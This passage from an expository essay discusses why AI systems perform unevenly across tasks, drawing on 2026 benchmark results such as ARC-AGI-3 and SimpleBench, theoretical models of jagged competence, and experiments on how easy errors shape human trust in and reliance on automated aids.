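The newer model was less jagged because it had improved more on the puzzles than in mathematics, where it had little room left to improve. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47, so the index can fall partly because the tests have become too easy. Morris and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration and leave measuring real models across many tasks to future research.

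Tests that are easy for people and hard for AI give a more up-to-date picture. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small puzzle games with no instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. Models are scored on how many moves they need compared with people playing for the first time, and a model gets 100 percent if it completes every level at least as efficiently as those people did.

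*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games was 0.51 percent in March and 7.78 percent in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record. The same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, so its score on the puzzle games was a very poor guide to its mathematical ability.

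The software around the model also contributed a lot to the low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level, but with these settings GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. Zeng and colleagues had the model write down each game's rules as a computer program and check the program against what happened in the game. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 percent on the public games, where it had scored 13 percent before.

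By December, models that could keep their reasoning had closed the gap with people. The standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to make, while the adapter also preserves the model's reasoning. The September figures for GPT-6 Astra in the table come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard set-up | With adapter |
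|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. Faisal says the next test in the series, planned for early 2027, will be about inventing new ideas, which few people find easy.

Models have also caught up on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many with a trick in the wording. In November 2025 the best model on SimpleBench's own site scored 76.4 percent, compared with 83.7 percent for people. According to the website Tabbit, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5 percent by September 2026. The human figure comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, so it could easily be off by two or three points,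 and it is safer to call the models level with people than ahead of them.

Scores on tests that are hard for people have risen too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. This fits the idea of one general ability better than the July results did. But all of these scores are averages over whole tests, so they don't show whether the remaining failures are on the cases people find hardest. A system with high scores can also still fail in ordinary use. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 alongside users' complaints about its failures.

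### Why better models can stay uneven

The economist Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, models mathematically how a system can improve a great deal and remain uneven. He places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The system knows the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. The true answer drifts at random from one task to the next, so the estimates get worse further from a known point. If the nearest known points on each side of a task are at distances *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is *ab*/(*a* + *b*). In a gap of length 8 between known points, this error is 2 in the middle and 0.875 one unit from the edge.

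Users spend more of their time in the wide gaps between known points than a simple average suggests. Gans compares the system to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone who walks across spends 80 percent of the distance on long spans, so the span she is on averages 6.8 metres over the walk. If the known points lie at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap.

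Adding known points makes the spans shorter but not more equal. With twice as many pylons, the spans are 1 and 4 metres long, and 80 percent of the walk is still on the long ones. Errors shrink everywhere, but the pattern of strong and weak places stays the same.

In Gans's model, a user gains 1 − (error/*q*) on each task she gives the system and 0 on each task she does without it, where *q* is larger when mistakes matter less. The average error over a span is one sixth of its length. If *q* is 1, the user of the original bridge gains an average of 0.67 per task in a short span and loses 0.33 per task in a long one. If she cannot tell the spans apart, she loses an average of 0.13 per task and should avoid the system. Using it only on the short spans would gain her 0.13 per task, averaged over all tasks. With twice as many pylons, she gains an average of 0.43 per task even without knowing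 where they are.

In this model, the gaps between known points are unrelated to what people find hard. A user who sees the system fail an easy task has probably found a wide gap, so she should be wary of relying on it for similar tasks. The failure only hints that the known points may be sparser overall than she thought, so she should lower her trust much less for more distant tasks.

Gans built a theory and did not measure any real system. Gaps in what a system has learned also don't explain all uneven performance. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network on rules that depended on a simpler set. The network only partly learned the simpler rules. It often misjudged cases close to a cutoff on a certain sum, although a probe, a tool that reads a network's internal activity, could recover that sum on 97 to 98 percent of the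 boards, so the network had the information but did not always use it correctly. Some of these problems appeared even when the researchers compared networks trained on identical data, so missing examples could not have caused them.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), another theoretical account, argues that performance plateaus below perfection as models grow, at a different level for each kind of task. The level is higher for tasks with checkable answers, such as formal proofs and computer code, than for ambiguous tasks such as creative writing. If that is right, even a very large model will have weak spots, and its failure at one kind of task will be a poor guide to its performance on others.

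### Twenty easy steps

Errors on easy tasks can still matter a great deal, because long jobs consist mostly of easy steps. A program that does a company's accounts has to open the right files, copy figures correctly and keep the dates straight. If a job has 20 steps and the program gets each one right 98 percent of the time, it will get all of them right only about 67 percent of the time (0.98 to the 20th power). This assumes that the errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

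Suppose that two of the 20 steps are hard, and the program gets each of those right only 80 percent of the time. It will get both hard steps right in 64 percent of jobs, and all 18 easy ones right in 70 percent. Although the program rarely fails any given easy step, errors on easy steps spoil nearly as many jobs as errors on hard ones.

For someone who plans to hand over long jobs, an easy error is therefore good evidence about what she most needs to know. A program that gets easy steps right 99.8 percent of the time will finish 96 percent of 20-step jobs without a mistake. If she thinks she is equally likely to have that program or the 98 percent one, seeing it fail on an easy step raises the chance that she has the worse one from 50 to 91 percent. This conclusion requires no assumptions about how the program does on hard tasks.

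Real errors are not independent. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares how often models follow a simple instruction with how often they follow all of ten nearly identical versions of it. On instructions about the number of words to write, GPT-5 followed the single instruction 96 percent of the time and all ten versions 88 percent of the time. For the smaller Qwen3-32B, the figures were 83 and 40 percent. If errors had been independent, the models would have followed all ten versions only about 66 and 16 percent of the time, so the failures were concentrated on certain instructions.

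When errors cluster, a program with the same average success rate will finish more jobs without a mistake, but the jobs it gets wrong will contain several. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that language models tend to follow one made-up statement with another in the same response, that this happens faster in bigger models, and that the models' own uncertainty is a poor predictor of it. A program that checks its work and corrects half of its mistakes will finish 82 percent of the 20-step jobs with no mistakes left, instead of 67 percent.

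Testing a model only once can miss this kind of unreliability. *Beyond accuracy* reports a study that ran twelve models three times each to test them as tools for automating medical assessments. Several made no errors when they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one run.

### Missing understanding

An error on an easy task might also mean that a system's successes on hard tasks are less impressive than they look. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add 50-digit numbers but may fail when given the prompt "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed when given "3913 + 92 =". A teacher who saw a child do this would suspect that the child didn't understand addition, and would want to know how the child had managed the long sums.

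*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) provides some evidence for this worry. The researchers gave language models a graduate economics exam and added an irrelevant detail to some of the problems. The detail lowered accuracy by an average of 13 percentage points. On problems that a model solved at least half the time without the detail, the loss was 21 points. A student who understood a problem would usually see that the detail did not matter.

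Irrelevant details did the most harm on problems that the models themselves rated as easy. The models rated each problem from 1 to 10 in a separate request, with instructions not to solve it. They could pick out the very hardest problems, but otherwise their ratings barely matched their success. So even a system's own estimate of what is easy may be a poor guide to where it will fail. The greater harm on easy problems is probably partly unavoidable, since an irrelevant detail can do little harm on a hard problem that the model would have got wrong anyway.

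Failing an easy task is weaker evidence that an AI system lacks understanding if a small change in the set-up fixes the failure. GPT-5.6 Sol had seemed unable to play the puzzle game, but it could work out the rules once it could remember its own reasoning. The network in the 2026 experiment on jagged competence had also learned much of what it needed, but made mistakes in using that knowledge.

### Quirks and cheap mistakes

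Some errors on easy tasks come from the form in which a system receives its input. Language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, which helps explain why earlier versions of ChatGPT miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT had meanwhile passed an MBA course in operations management. An employer who wanted help with scheduling would have learned very little from the miscount. In the puzzle games, a newer example, people see a coloured picture while the model receives a grid of numbers.

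For most users, though, the set-up is part of the product. Someone who buys access to GPT-6.2 Astra through software that discards its reasoning will get results like the 70 percent in the table, however well the model does elsewhere. An error on an easy task is then good evidence about the product they bought, even though it is poor evidence about the model.

Easy errors are also less worrying because people can catch them. In the luggage example, the inspector would catch every mistake made by the aid that fails on easy scans, but would miss seven of the other aid's ten mistakes.

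People don't always catch errors on easy questions, however. Zhou and colleagues asked participants to judge whether answers from language models were correct. Participants rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions or to anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, which are simple to check. In the other kinds of task, they accepted too many wrong answers even when the questions were easy. Newer models also made checking harder, because they often gave plausible wrong answers where older ones had given no usable answer.

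The advantage disappears if nobody checks the program's work. When a program works through 20 steps on its own, nobody will notice that it copied the wrong figure at step 7, and the next 13 steps may depend on that figure. If the airport let the luggage aid clear bags without an inspector, the rifle would go onto the plane.

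## How do people decide where to use an AI system with uneven skills?

People get the most from an AI system with uneven skills by giving it the tasks it does better than humans and keeping the rest. They have to know which tasks those are, and they will probably start by guessing from what humans find hard.

That guess can mislead her. After the system fails at an easy task, she may keep it away from hard tasks that it does well, and after it succeeds at a hard task, she may trust it with easy tasks that it does badly.

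In the mathematics experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, a problem's difficulty affected people's estimates more when ChatGPT solved it than when it failed. Seeing ChatGPT solve a hard problem raised people's estimates of its chances on another hard problem by about 13 points more than seeing it solve an easy one. The gap between seeing it fail an easy problem and seeing it fail a hard one was 5 points.

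### Everything or nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux modeled a firm that repeatedly chooses whether to give tasks to people or to an AI system and learns from the results. Some tasks are easy for people and others are hard, and the firm can assign each kind separately. The firm knows how good people are at both kinds, but it learns about the AI only by watching it work. If it gives the AI only hard tasks, it never sees how the AI does on easy ones. The firm also projects fully, meaning it assumes that the AI has a single level of ability and that tasks hard for people are also hard for the AI.

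The researchers asked which choices would last under these assumptions. A choice lasts if its results lead the firm to an estimate of the AI's ability that still makes the choice look best. Economists call such a choice a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

Suppose a homework service receives equal numbers of easy and hard maths questions. Its tutors answer 78 percent of the easy ones and 23 percent of the hard ones correctly, while an AI system answers 66 percent of each kind correctly. The service has four options.

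| Questions given to the AI | Average correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.1 |
| Only easy | 8.9 |
| Only hard | 14.4 |
| All | 13.2 |

The manager should give the AI only the hard questions. Suppose she starts with that policy, projects fully, and judges ability by the item response formula that produced the inspector's 13 and 36 percent. She sees the AI get 66 percent of the hard questions right, against the tutors' 23. From that score she expects it to get about 96 percent of the easy questions right, so she gives it those too. It gets only 66 percent of them right, and she lowers her estimate of its ability. But under the estimate that best fits both results, she still expects it to get 90 percent of easy questions and 42 percent of hard ones right. Both figures are better than the tutors', so she keeps using the AI for everything.

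A more cautious manager might try the AI on easy questions first. She sees it get 66 percent right, compared with 78 percent for the tutors, and concludes that it is less able than they are. By the same formula, she expects it to get only 14 percent of the hard questions right, so she stops using it and never learns that it would have gotten 66 percent of them right.

Dreyfuss and Raux prove that this holds generally under full projection. Using the AI for only one kind of task never lasts, because the firm takes a good result on that kind as evidence that the AI is better at both, and a poor result as evidence that it is worse at both. Not using the AI at all can always last, because the firm sees no results that would change its mind. Using it for everything lasts only if its combined record is good enough. With the formula above and equal numbers of questions, the AI's two success rates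 must add up to more than the tutors' two, which total 101.

The same rule makes firms adopt an improving system late and then use it too widely. The tutors get 78 percent of easy questions and 23 percent of hard ones right, which adds up to 101. When the AI gets 45 percent of both kinds right, it already beats the tutors on hard questions by 22 points, but its rates add up to only 90, so the manager has no lasting reason to use it. At 51 percent its rates add up to 102, and she can settle on using it for everything, although the tutors are 27 points better on easy questions.

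The theorem describes an extreme case. The model assumes that the manager never concludes her theory is wrong, even when it predicts that the AI will get 90 percent of the easy questions right and she sees it get 66 percent. It also assumes that she puts all her weight on human difficulty. In this example, she could settle on the best policy if she put less than about a quarter of the weight on human difficulty and the rest on what is actually hard for the AI.

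### Morgan and the black box

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the model in August 2024, using the success rates of the homework service. They expected people to project more onto an AI that seemed human, so they showed some participants "Morgan" and others a "black box". Morgan had a human-like logo, typed out its answers and was described in the active voice. The black box was described in the passive voice, with no reference to a human.

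Participants saw 60 maths problems in random order, 30 from an easy set with a blue border and 30 from a hard set with a green border. They gave each problem to either the AI or a randomly chosen person, learned whether the answer given was right, and earned three cents if it was. At the end they chose who should solve ten more problems from each set, with up to two dollars at stake.

| Final choice | Morgan | Black box |
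|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = .016 and p = .046), but the groups were small. The percentages correspond to 20 and 32 of the 58 people who met Morgan, and 9 and 43 of the 59 who met the black box. (The article's main text reverses the group sizes, but only the sizes given here fit its percentages.) The data are compatible with a gain in best choices of from less than 1 to about 35 percentage points.

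The table also shows that most people in both groups used the AI only where it was better, which a fully projecting person never does, according to the theorem. If they had started with the idea that the AI has a single level of ability, sixty results were apparently enough for them to drop it.

These figures come from the second of two samples. In the first, the Morgan group had 150 people and the black box group had 159. The black box again reduced the share who used AI for everything, but it did not increase the share who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think this was because participants, who did not have to solve the problems themselves, often misjudged which set was harder for people. When they counted the choices that fitted each participant's own view of which set was harder, the black box group did better. They then recruited the second, smaller sample and told participants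 that the blue problems were at grade-school level and the green ones at high-school level.

*Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs* (Raux, 2024), the plan for the experiment, specified 150 to 160 people per group and predicted an effect on using AI for everything and a smaller one on making the best choices. With a sample of the planned size, the experiment confirmed the first prediction but not the second.

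### Less projection or lower expectations?

The black box may have worked simply by making people expect less of the AI. Participants estimated success rates before and after the 60 problems. Their average estimates, in percent, were:

| | AI, easy | AI, hard | People, easy | People, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan, before | 89 | 79 | 75 | 53 |
| Morgan, after | 71 | 70 | 72 | 48 |
| Black box, before | 75 | 63 | 74 | 49 |
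| Black box, after | 61 | 65 | 69 | 42 |
| True rate | 66 | 66 | 78 | 23 |

People initially rated the black box's chances about 15 points lower overall than Morgan's, but the gap they expected between easy and hard problems was 12 points for the black box and 10 for Morgan. If the black box had made people project less, its gap should have been smaller.

By the end, neither group thought that the AI did much worse on hard problems. People who met Morgan thought it was about as good as a person on easy ones, so many of them had little reason to prefer either. People who met the black box thought it was 8 points worse than a person on easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux found that adjusting for people's starting estimates hardly changed the difference in final choices, but they did not adjust for the estimates people held when they made the choice.

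Comparing individuals in the first sample gives better evidence of projection. Among people who met Morgan, those who initially gave the AI 10 points more on easy problems also gave it about 4.5 points more on hard ones, compared with 1.5 points for the black box. After the 60 problems, these differences fell to 2.6 points for Morgan and 0.7 for the black box. People who met Morgan therefore seem to have treated the two skills as more closely linked, though less so as they saw more results.

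Chance may also explain some of the choices to use AI for everything. People who met Morgan gave it an average of 14 of the 30 easy problems and gave the other 16 to a person. With so few results, Morgan will look better than people on easy problems about one time in four, even though it is 12 points worse. People also lost little by making this mistake. Using the AI for everything instead of only for hard problems led to an average of 1.2 fewer correct answers out of 20, a loss of about 12 cents.

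The experiment provides little evidence about people who avoid an AI system because of its easy errors. Dreyfuss and Raux chose the success rates to make overuse likely, and only 13 of the 117 people in the second sample chose to use the AI for nothing or for easy problems only. In the plan, Raux described a further experiment with easier problems, to be run only if time and budget allowed, that would test whether a human-like presentation makes people more likely to reject AI altogether. In the homework example, rejecting the AI means 4.3 fewer correct answers out of 20, more than three times the loss from overusing it.

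### From one answer to the next

The maths problems all belonged to one subject, but people ask the same chatbot about many. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied what people infer about a chatbot's other answers from seeing one. They asked online participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 before-and-after estimates, using questions from 79 tasks that included law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

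For most pairs of questions picked at random, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model on the early responses to find pairs that would change people's estimates. In a final test, given one pair that changed estimates and one that didn't, the model identified the one that did 81 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a rule based only on whether the first answer was correct. So people's inferences are limited but follow patterns.

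People drew more inferences from wrong answers than from right ones. For random pairs of questions, the trained model predicted a 46 percent chance that a person would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32 percent chance after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would probably not affect what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer probably would. The ability model predicts this for errors on easy questions, although Vafa and colleagues stress that the pattern does not hold for every pair.

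The examples also include misplaced trust. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, answered a question about income and consumer spending correctly, which made people more confident that it could do basic arithmetic. It then got basic arithmetic wrong. In another case, it kept track of the players' positions in a football match but failed a question with almost the same wording.

Errors like these can make a better model more harmful than a worse one. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user who has only seen the first model do arithmetic will use it for that and always get right answers. A user who sees the second solve a multivariable problem may give it all her mathematics. If her questions are split evenly among arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus,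 a third of its answers will be wrong.

The researchers then tested eight real models to see how well people's expectations would match what each could do. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, worked best for people who would use a model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong. But it came last for people who would use a model only if they were 99 percent sure of the answer. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

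The differences behind that conclusion are tiny. When mistakes matter this much, a model's score is roughly the average doubt people would have about the answers it gets wrong. GPT-4 scored 0.379, and the best of the eight, a much smaller model called Alpaca, scored 0.392. On average, people would have given either model a slightly better than 60 percent chance of being right on questions it got wrong. The order of the models may be partly chance, because the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and from predicted rather than measured beliefs. But the scores suggest that people are poor at predicting where any of these models would fail.

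### One assistant, three kinds of task

In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants did ten problems in each of three tasks, which came in random order. The simulated AI assistant was right on 30 percent of the grammar problems, 60 percent of the travel problems and 90 percent of the image problems. For each problem, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the AI's chance of getting the next problem right.

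People who rated the AI 10 points higher on one task expected it to do 3 to 4 points better on the next. Once Biswas and colleagues accounted for these beliefs, the AI's actual record on the earlier task made no further difference. They treat any carry-over as a mistake because the tasks were unrelated. That is a strict standard, since participants could not know whether a system that was bad at grammar would also be bad at planning trips. Someone who believed that an AI's skills at different tasks correlate at about 0.3 would carry over roughly as much as the participants did.

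Some of the carry-over may also come from people who expect a lot of any machine. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point measure of general trust in automation started each task with an estimate about 8 points higher. The main analysis allowed for stable differences between people, but it had only two carry-overs per person.

Suppose an assistant's poor grammar lowers a user's estimate of it by 30 points. When she starts planning trips with it, her estimate will be about 9 points too low. According to the researchers' model of when people let the AI answer, that would reduce the share of trips she hands over from, say, 50 percent to 46 percent. The extra doubt from a single easy error would carry over as less than 2 points and change that share by about 1 point at most.

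The lost trust also comes back slowly, because participants revised their estimates at only about half the standard rate. If the user's starting belief counts for as much as ten results, ten more results should halve her 9-point error. At half that rate, her estimate will still be more than 6 points too low. Slow revision also means that one silly mistake will lower her estimate less than it should.

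The researchers placed the AI's errors at random within each task, so the experiment doesn't show whether errors on easy cases carry over more than errors on hard ones. They also note that the three tasks differed in difficulty. The AI's accuracy on each task was fixed, so the experiment cannot separate how people react to a weak assistant from how they react to a weak grammar checker.

### What people never try

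Participants in that experiment saw the AI's answer even when they had chosen to do the problem themselves. Outside a laboratory, someone who writes her own letter doesn't find out how well a chatbot would have written it. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants likewise saw only the results of the helper they had picked, which is how avoidance can last in their model.

Gans calls a similar problem the abstention trap. If people try an AI system only on tasks that they already think are safe, they may never discover that it has become good at others. A bad first impression and no reason to look again are enough to cause this, even without projection. Someone who saw a system fail at an easy task in 2024 could still be avoiding it in 2026 for hard tasks that it now does well.

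Projection does less harm when people's idea of what is hard roughly matches what is hard for the machine. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of language models on Dutch word puzzles, found that models generally did better on puzzles that more people had judged correctly. Projection also does less harm when the system beats people at everything. Dreyfuss and Raux also gave their maths problems to GPT-4, which solved about 98 percent of the easiest and, judging by the fitted line, around 90 percent of the hardest. If the homework service had used GPT-4, the best policy would have been to give it every question, and a manager who projected fully could have chosen that policy for the wrong reason.

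People may also give AI easy tasks without thinking about its accuracy. In experiments reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy" or to work out which day comes two days after Monday, but 54 percent used it for the first task and more than 21 percent for the second. Actual use differed significantly from predicted use on 8 of the 12 easy tasks, but on only 3 of the 12 difficult ones. People also overestimated how much AI would help them with simple tasks. Someone who has lost trust in a chatbot because of a silly mistake may therefore say she will do easy tasks herself but still use the chatbot for them.

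## What reduces the loss of trust, and at what cost?

People who give up on a good system after a silly mistake also lose its help with the cases they find hard. Researchers have tried several ways to prevent this. Most raise trust, but they often also raise it where it isn't warranted.

### Explaining why the aid errs

In three more studies, reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. Students who knew the reason also relied on the aid more.

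It can be sensible to keep trusting a machine after an easy error if its cause has been explained. Suppose a luggage inspector is told that her automated aid works from outlines and therefore has trouble with rifles that lie at unusual angles. When it misses such a rifle, she learns something about how it handles angles but very little about how it handles blades behind laptops. In the 2006 experiments by Madhavan and colleagues, trust seems to have fallen because doubts about easy cases spread to difficult ones, and a good explanation could prevent that.

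But a poor aid's errors can have an equally good explanation. Dzindolet and colleagues found that knowing why the aid might err increased trust and reliance even when the trust was unwarranted. Knowing why an aid errs does not tell people how often it will, and the students seem to have taken the explanation as a reason to overlook the errors. An airport that explained its aid's mistakes would therefore benefit if the aid was good and be worse off if it was bad, and it could not tell which from its inspectors' renewed trust.

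Many newer systems give a reason for each answer instead of a general account of their weaknesses. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested this kind of explanation in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, with 218 people who judged six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each applicant's CV, saw an algorithm's estimate of the applicant's suitability, and gave their own estimate from 0 to 100. The researchers took the judgments of six graduate students in psychology as the correct answer. The algorithm's estimates were accurate for three applicants and 40 percent too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five factors, such as grades and work experience, had affected the algorithm's estimate.

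When the estimates were too low, people who saw the charts stayed closer to them than people who did not, by about a third of a standard deviation (p = .003), even though the charts were meant to make those errors easier to catch. One chart showed that an applicant's final grade had sharply lowered his estimate, but his CV showed that the grade was above average. When the estimates were accurate, the charts made no difference.

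People who saw the charts rated their understanding of the algorithm higher, at 3.04 on a five-point scale, against 2.58 for the others. But they found the wrong estimates no more unexpected than the others did. To benefit from a chart, they had to check it against the CV, and some may have thought a tidy chart made this unnecessary. Hunsicker and colleagues found the effect in an exploratory analysis after their planned analysis showed no benefit, so the finding needs repeating, though it agrees with the result from 2003.

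### Warning people in advance

A designer can also tell users how often the aid will be wrong. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 adults, most about 20 years old, looked for mines in sonar images of the seafloor. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it identified as a mine. It was right on 83 of every 100 images throughout, but its mix of errors varied. In one block of 100 images it raised 12 false alarms and missed 5 mines, and in another it raised 6 false alarms and missed 11. The researchers told one group the false-alarm rate before each block and did not tell the other group.

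The group that knew the rate trusted the aid more (p = .040) and answered more consistently. People in the other group reported mines more readily when the aid raised more false alarms, even though half the images in each block contained a mine.

Participants heard false-alarm rates of 24 and 12 percent of trials. These were actually percentages of the images without a mine, so anyone who took the announcement literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as there were. People trusted the aid more anyway, which suggests that the candour mattered more to them than the number.

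The warning did not help participants find mines. After some practice, they were right 84 percent of the time without the aid and 81 or 82 percent of the time with it, and the more trusting group did not do significantly better than the other. If participants' errors had been unrelated to the aid's, someone who weighed its advice correctly would have been right about 90 percent of the time.

An operator can use an error rate to judge how wary to be on average, but not which images to be wary of. Madhavan and colleagues had recommended telling operators what the automation cannot do. Pharmer and colleagues came closer to this in the first of their two experiments with a ship-steering aid. They told students beforehand that the aid weighed how far apart the ships would pass, how far the manoeuvre would take the ship off course, and the rule that a ship should normally turn right and pass behind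 the other one.

In an earlier experiment, where the aid ignored the rule, students followed 66 percent of its correct recommendations to turn. In the new experiment, they followed 72 percent. Most of the improvement came from correct advice to turn left, against the rule, which students followed 61 percent of the time instead of 48. They also followed wrong advice less often, 68 percent of the time instead of 85.

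A warning should get people to follow more good advice and less bad advice, and none of the other explanations or warnings described here did both. The comparison is weak, though, because it is between two separate groups of students, each student saw only four wrong recommendations, and the researchers changed how the aid worked as well as what they told people about it. They also give conflicting accounts of whether the students steered more safely as a result.

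In the second experiment, half the students saw a rating of how confident the aid was in each recommendation. The ratings made no significant difference to trust, safety or how often students followed the aid. Students followed correct advice 76 percent of the time with the ratings and 74.5 percent without them. They followed wrong advice more often with the ratings (61 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent without), but with 56 students this difference could easily be chance.

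The aid's confidence ratings were not very informative. On easy problems it was always right but showed only 75 to 80 percent confidence. On difficult ones it was right 59 percent of the time but showed 65 to 69 percent confidence. A student who believed the ratings would have trusted the aid too little on easy problems and too much on difficult ones, so the experiment is a poor guide to what accurate ratings could do.

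Presenting a machine more plainly can also act as a kind of warning, but people who encountered Dreyfuss and Raux's black box expected less of it even on the hard problems, where it was much better than a person.

### Making the errors predictable

People who know which cases a machine gets wrong can overrule it on those and follow it on the rest. In the terms of Anthis and colleagues, they have clarity about the machine, even if it does not fail where they would have expected. But it is difficult to get people to see the pattern in its errors.

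In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi made three kinds of aid that were equally accurate but erred on different questions. The tasks were to judge from a photograph whether someone was over 21, to predict from a profile whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, and to predict from a summary of a speed date whether one person wanted to see the other again. To learn which questions people found hard, the researchers first had 305 people answer them without help. One kind of aid erred on the questions people most often got wrong, another on the questions they most often got right, and the third at random.

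Another 596 people each worked with one aid, answering every question before and after seeing its advice. They learned whether they and the aid had been right on the first 25 questions, but not on the next 25, when money was at stake.

The aid that failed on easy questions had the simplest weakness to learn, since it was wrong wherever the answer was most obvious to people. Yet participants rated it about 0.2 points less predictable on a five-point scale than the aid that erred at random, and 0.6 points less than the aid with human errors. They were probably guessing that the aid would answer as they did, and that guess is wrong more often with this kind of aid. A regular pattern of errors is therefore not enough to make an aid seem predictable. People may also need someone to point out the pattern, since answering 25 questions with feedback was not enough here.

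Learning a machine's pattern of errors also prepares the user for only one version of it. Suppose an aid gets 90 of 100 scans right and fails only on rifles at odd angles. The inspector has learned this, so she decides those ten scans herself and follows the aid on the others, and together they get all 100 right. Then the supplier installs a version that gets 94 right, but its six errors are on scans of laptops, which the old version never got wrong. If she keeps working the same way and doesn't catch the new errors, she and the aid will get 94 right, six fewer than before, even though the aid has improved.

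The supplier could avoid this by requiring that a new version make no errors that the old one did not make, but it might then have to give up some of the improvement. It could also tell inspectors what had changed, but they would then have to learn the new version's errors from scratch. Companies now often replace an AI model within months, so chatbot users may have to relearn its weaknesses several times a year.

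### Building machines that fail where people fail

If errors on easy cases reduce trust, a designer could try to build a machine that errs only on cases people find hard. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues mention a standard the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested, under which a system may make mistakes a person might make but should avoid ones people would find absurd.

Their participants did prefer such an aid. They thought the aid with human errors was 6 percentage points more accurate than the aid that failed on easy questions, although the two were equally accurate, and they rated it 0.4 points more useful on a five-point scale. The 6-point gap is close to the 5 and 7 points in the experiments with school mathematics and shoppers' sentences. Nearly all of it came from people marking down the aid that failed on easy questions, since they thought the aid that erred at random was only about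 1 point less accurate than the aid with human errors.

The table shows how often the advice contradicted a person's first answer, and how often the person then switched. The last two columns are estimates from the researchers' regression.

| Where the aid erred | Advice contradicted the first answer | People switched when the advice was right | People switched when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
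| Where people usually err | 26% | 47% | 34% |
| At random | 44% | 37% | 21% |
| Where people are usually right | 57% | 36% | 12% |

People were more open to advice from the aid that made humanlike errors, including its bad advice, which they accepted almost three times as often as bad advice from the aid that failed on easy questions. This is unsurprising, since they could see for themselves when an easy answer was wrong.

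The aid with human errors also could help people less, because its answers mostly matched what they already thought. People often rejected the advice of the aid with easy errors, but its answers differed from theirs so often that they still switched to them on 15 of every 100 questions, compared with 11 for the aid with human errors. The aid with easy errors also improved their accuracy slightly more, though this difference was only just significant.

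The two luggage aids show how large the loss can be. The inspector alone gets 93 of the 100 scans right, missing seven of the ten hard ones. The aid that fails on the ten hard scans is also wrong on the seven she misses, so she would still get 93 right even if she took only its good advice. If she always followed it, she would get 90. The aid that fails on the easy scans could take her to 100 if she took only its good advice.

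She will not do as well as that. If she switched answers at the rates in the table, she would accept about two or three of the seven useful corrections and give up her correct answer on one easy scan, ending up at about 94. The aid that errs as she does, which she liked better, would have cost the airport money and left her at about 92, slightly worse than if she had worked alone.

The example understates the value of an aid that is always right on easy cases, because it assumes that she never gets an easy scan wrong. Real inspectors get tired, and such an aid will catch their slips. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that, on questions most people got right, the aid that made humanlike errors helped many of the rest correct their answers, while the other aid led some people to abandon right ones.

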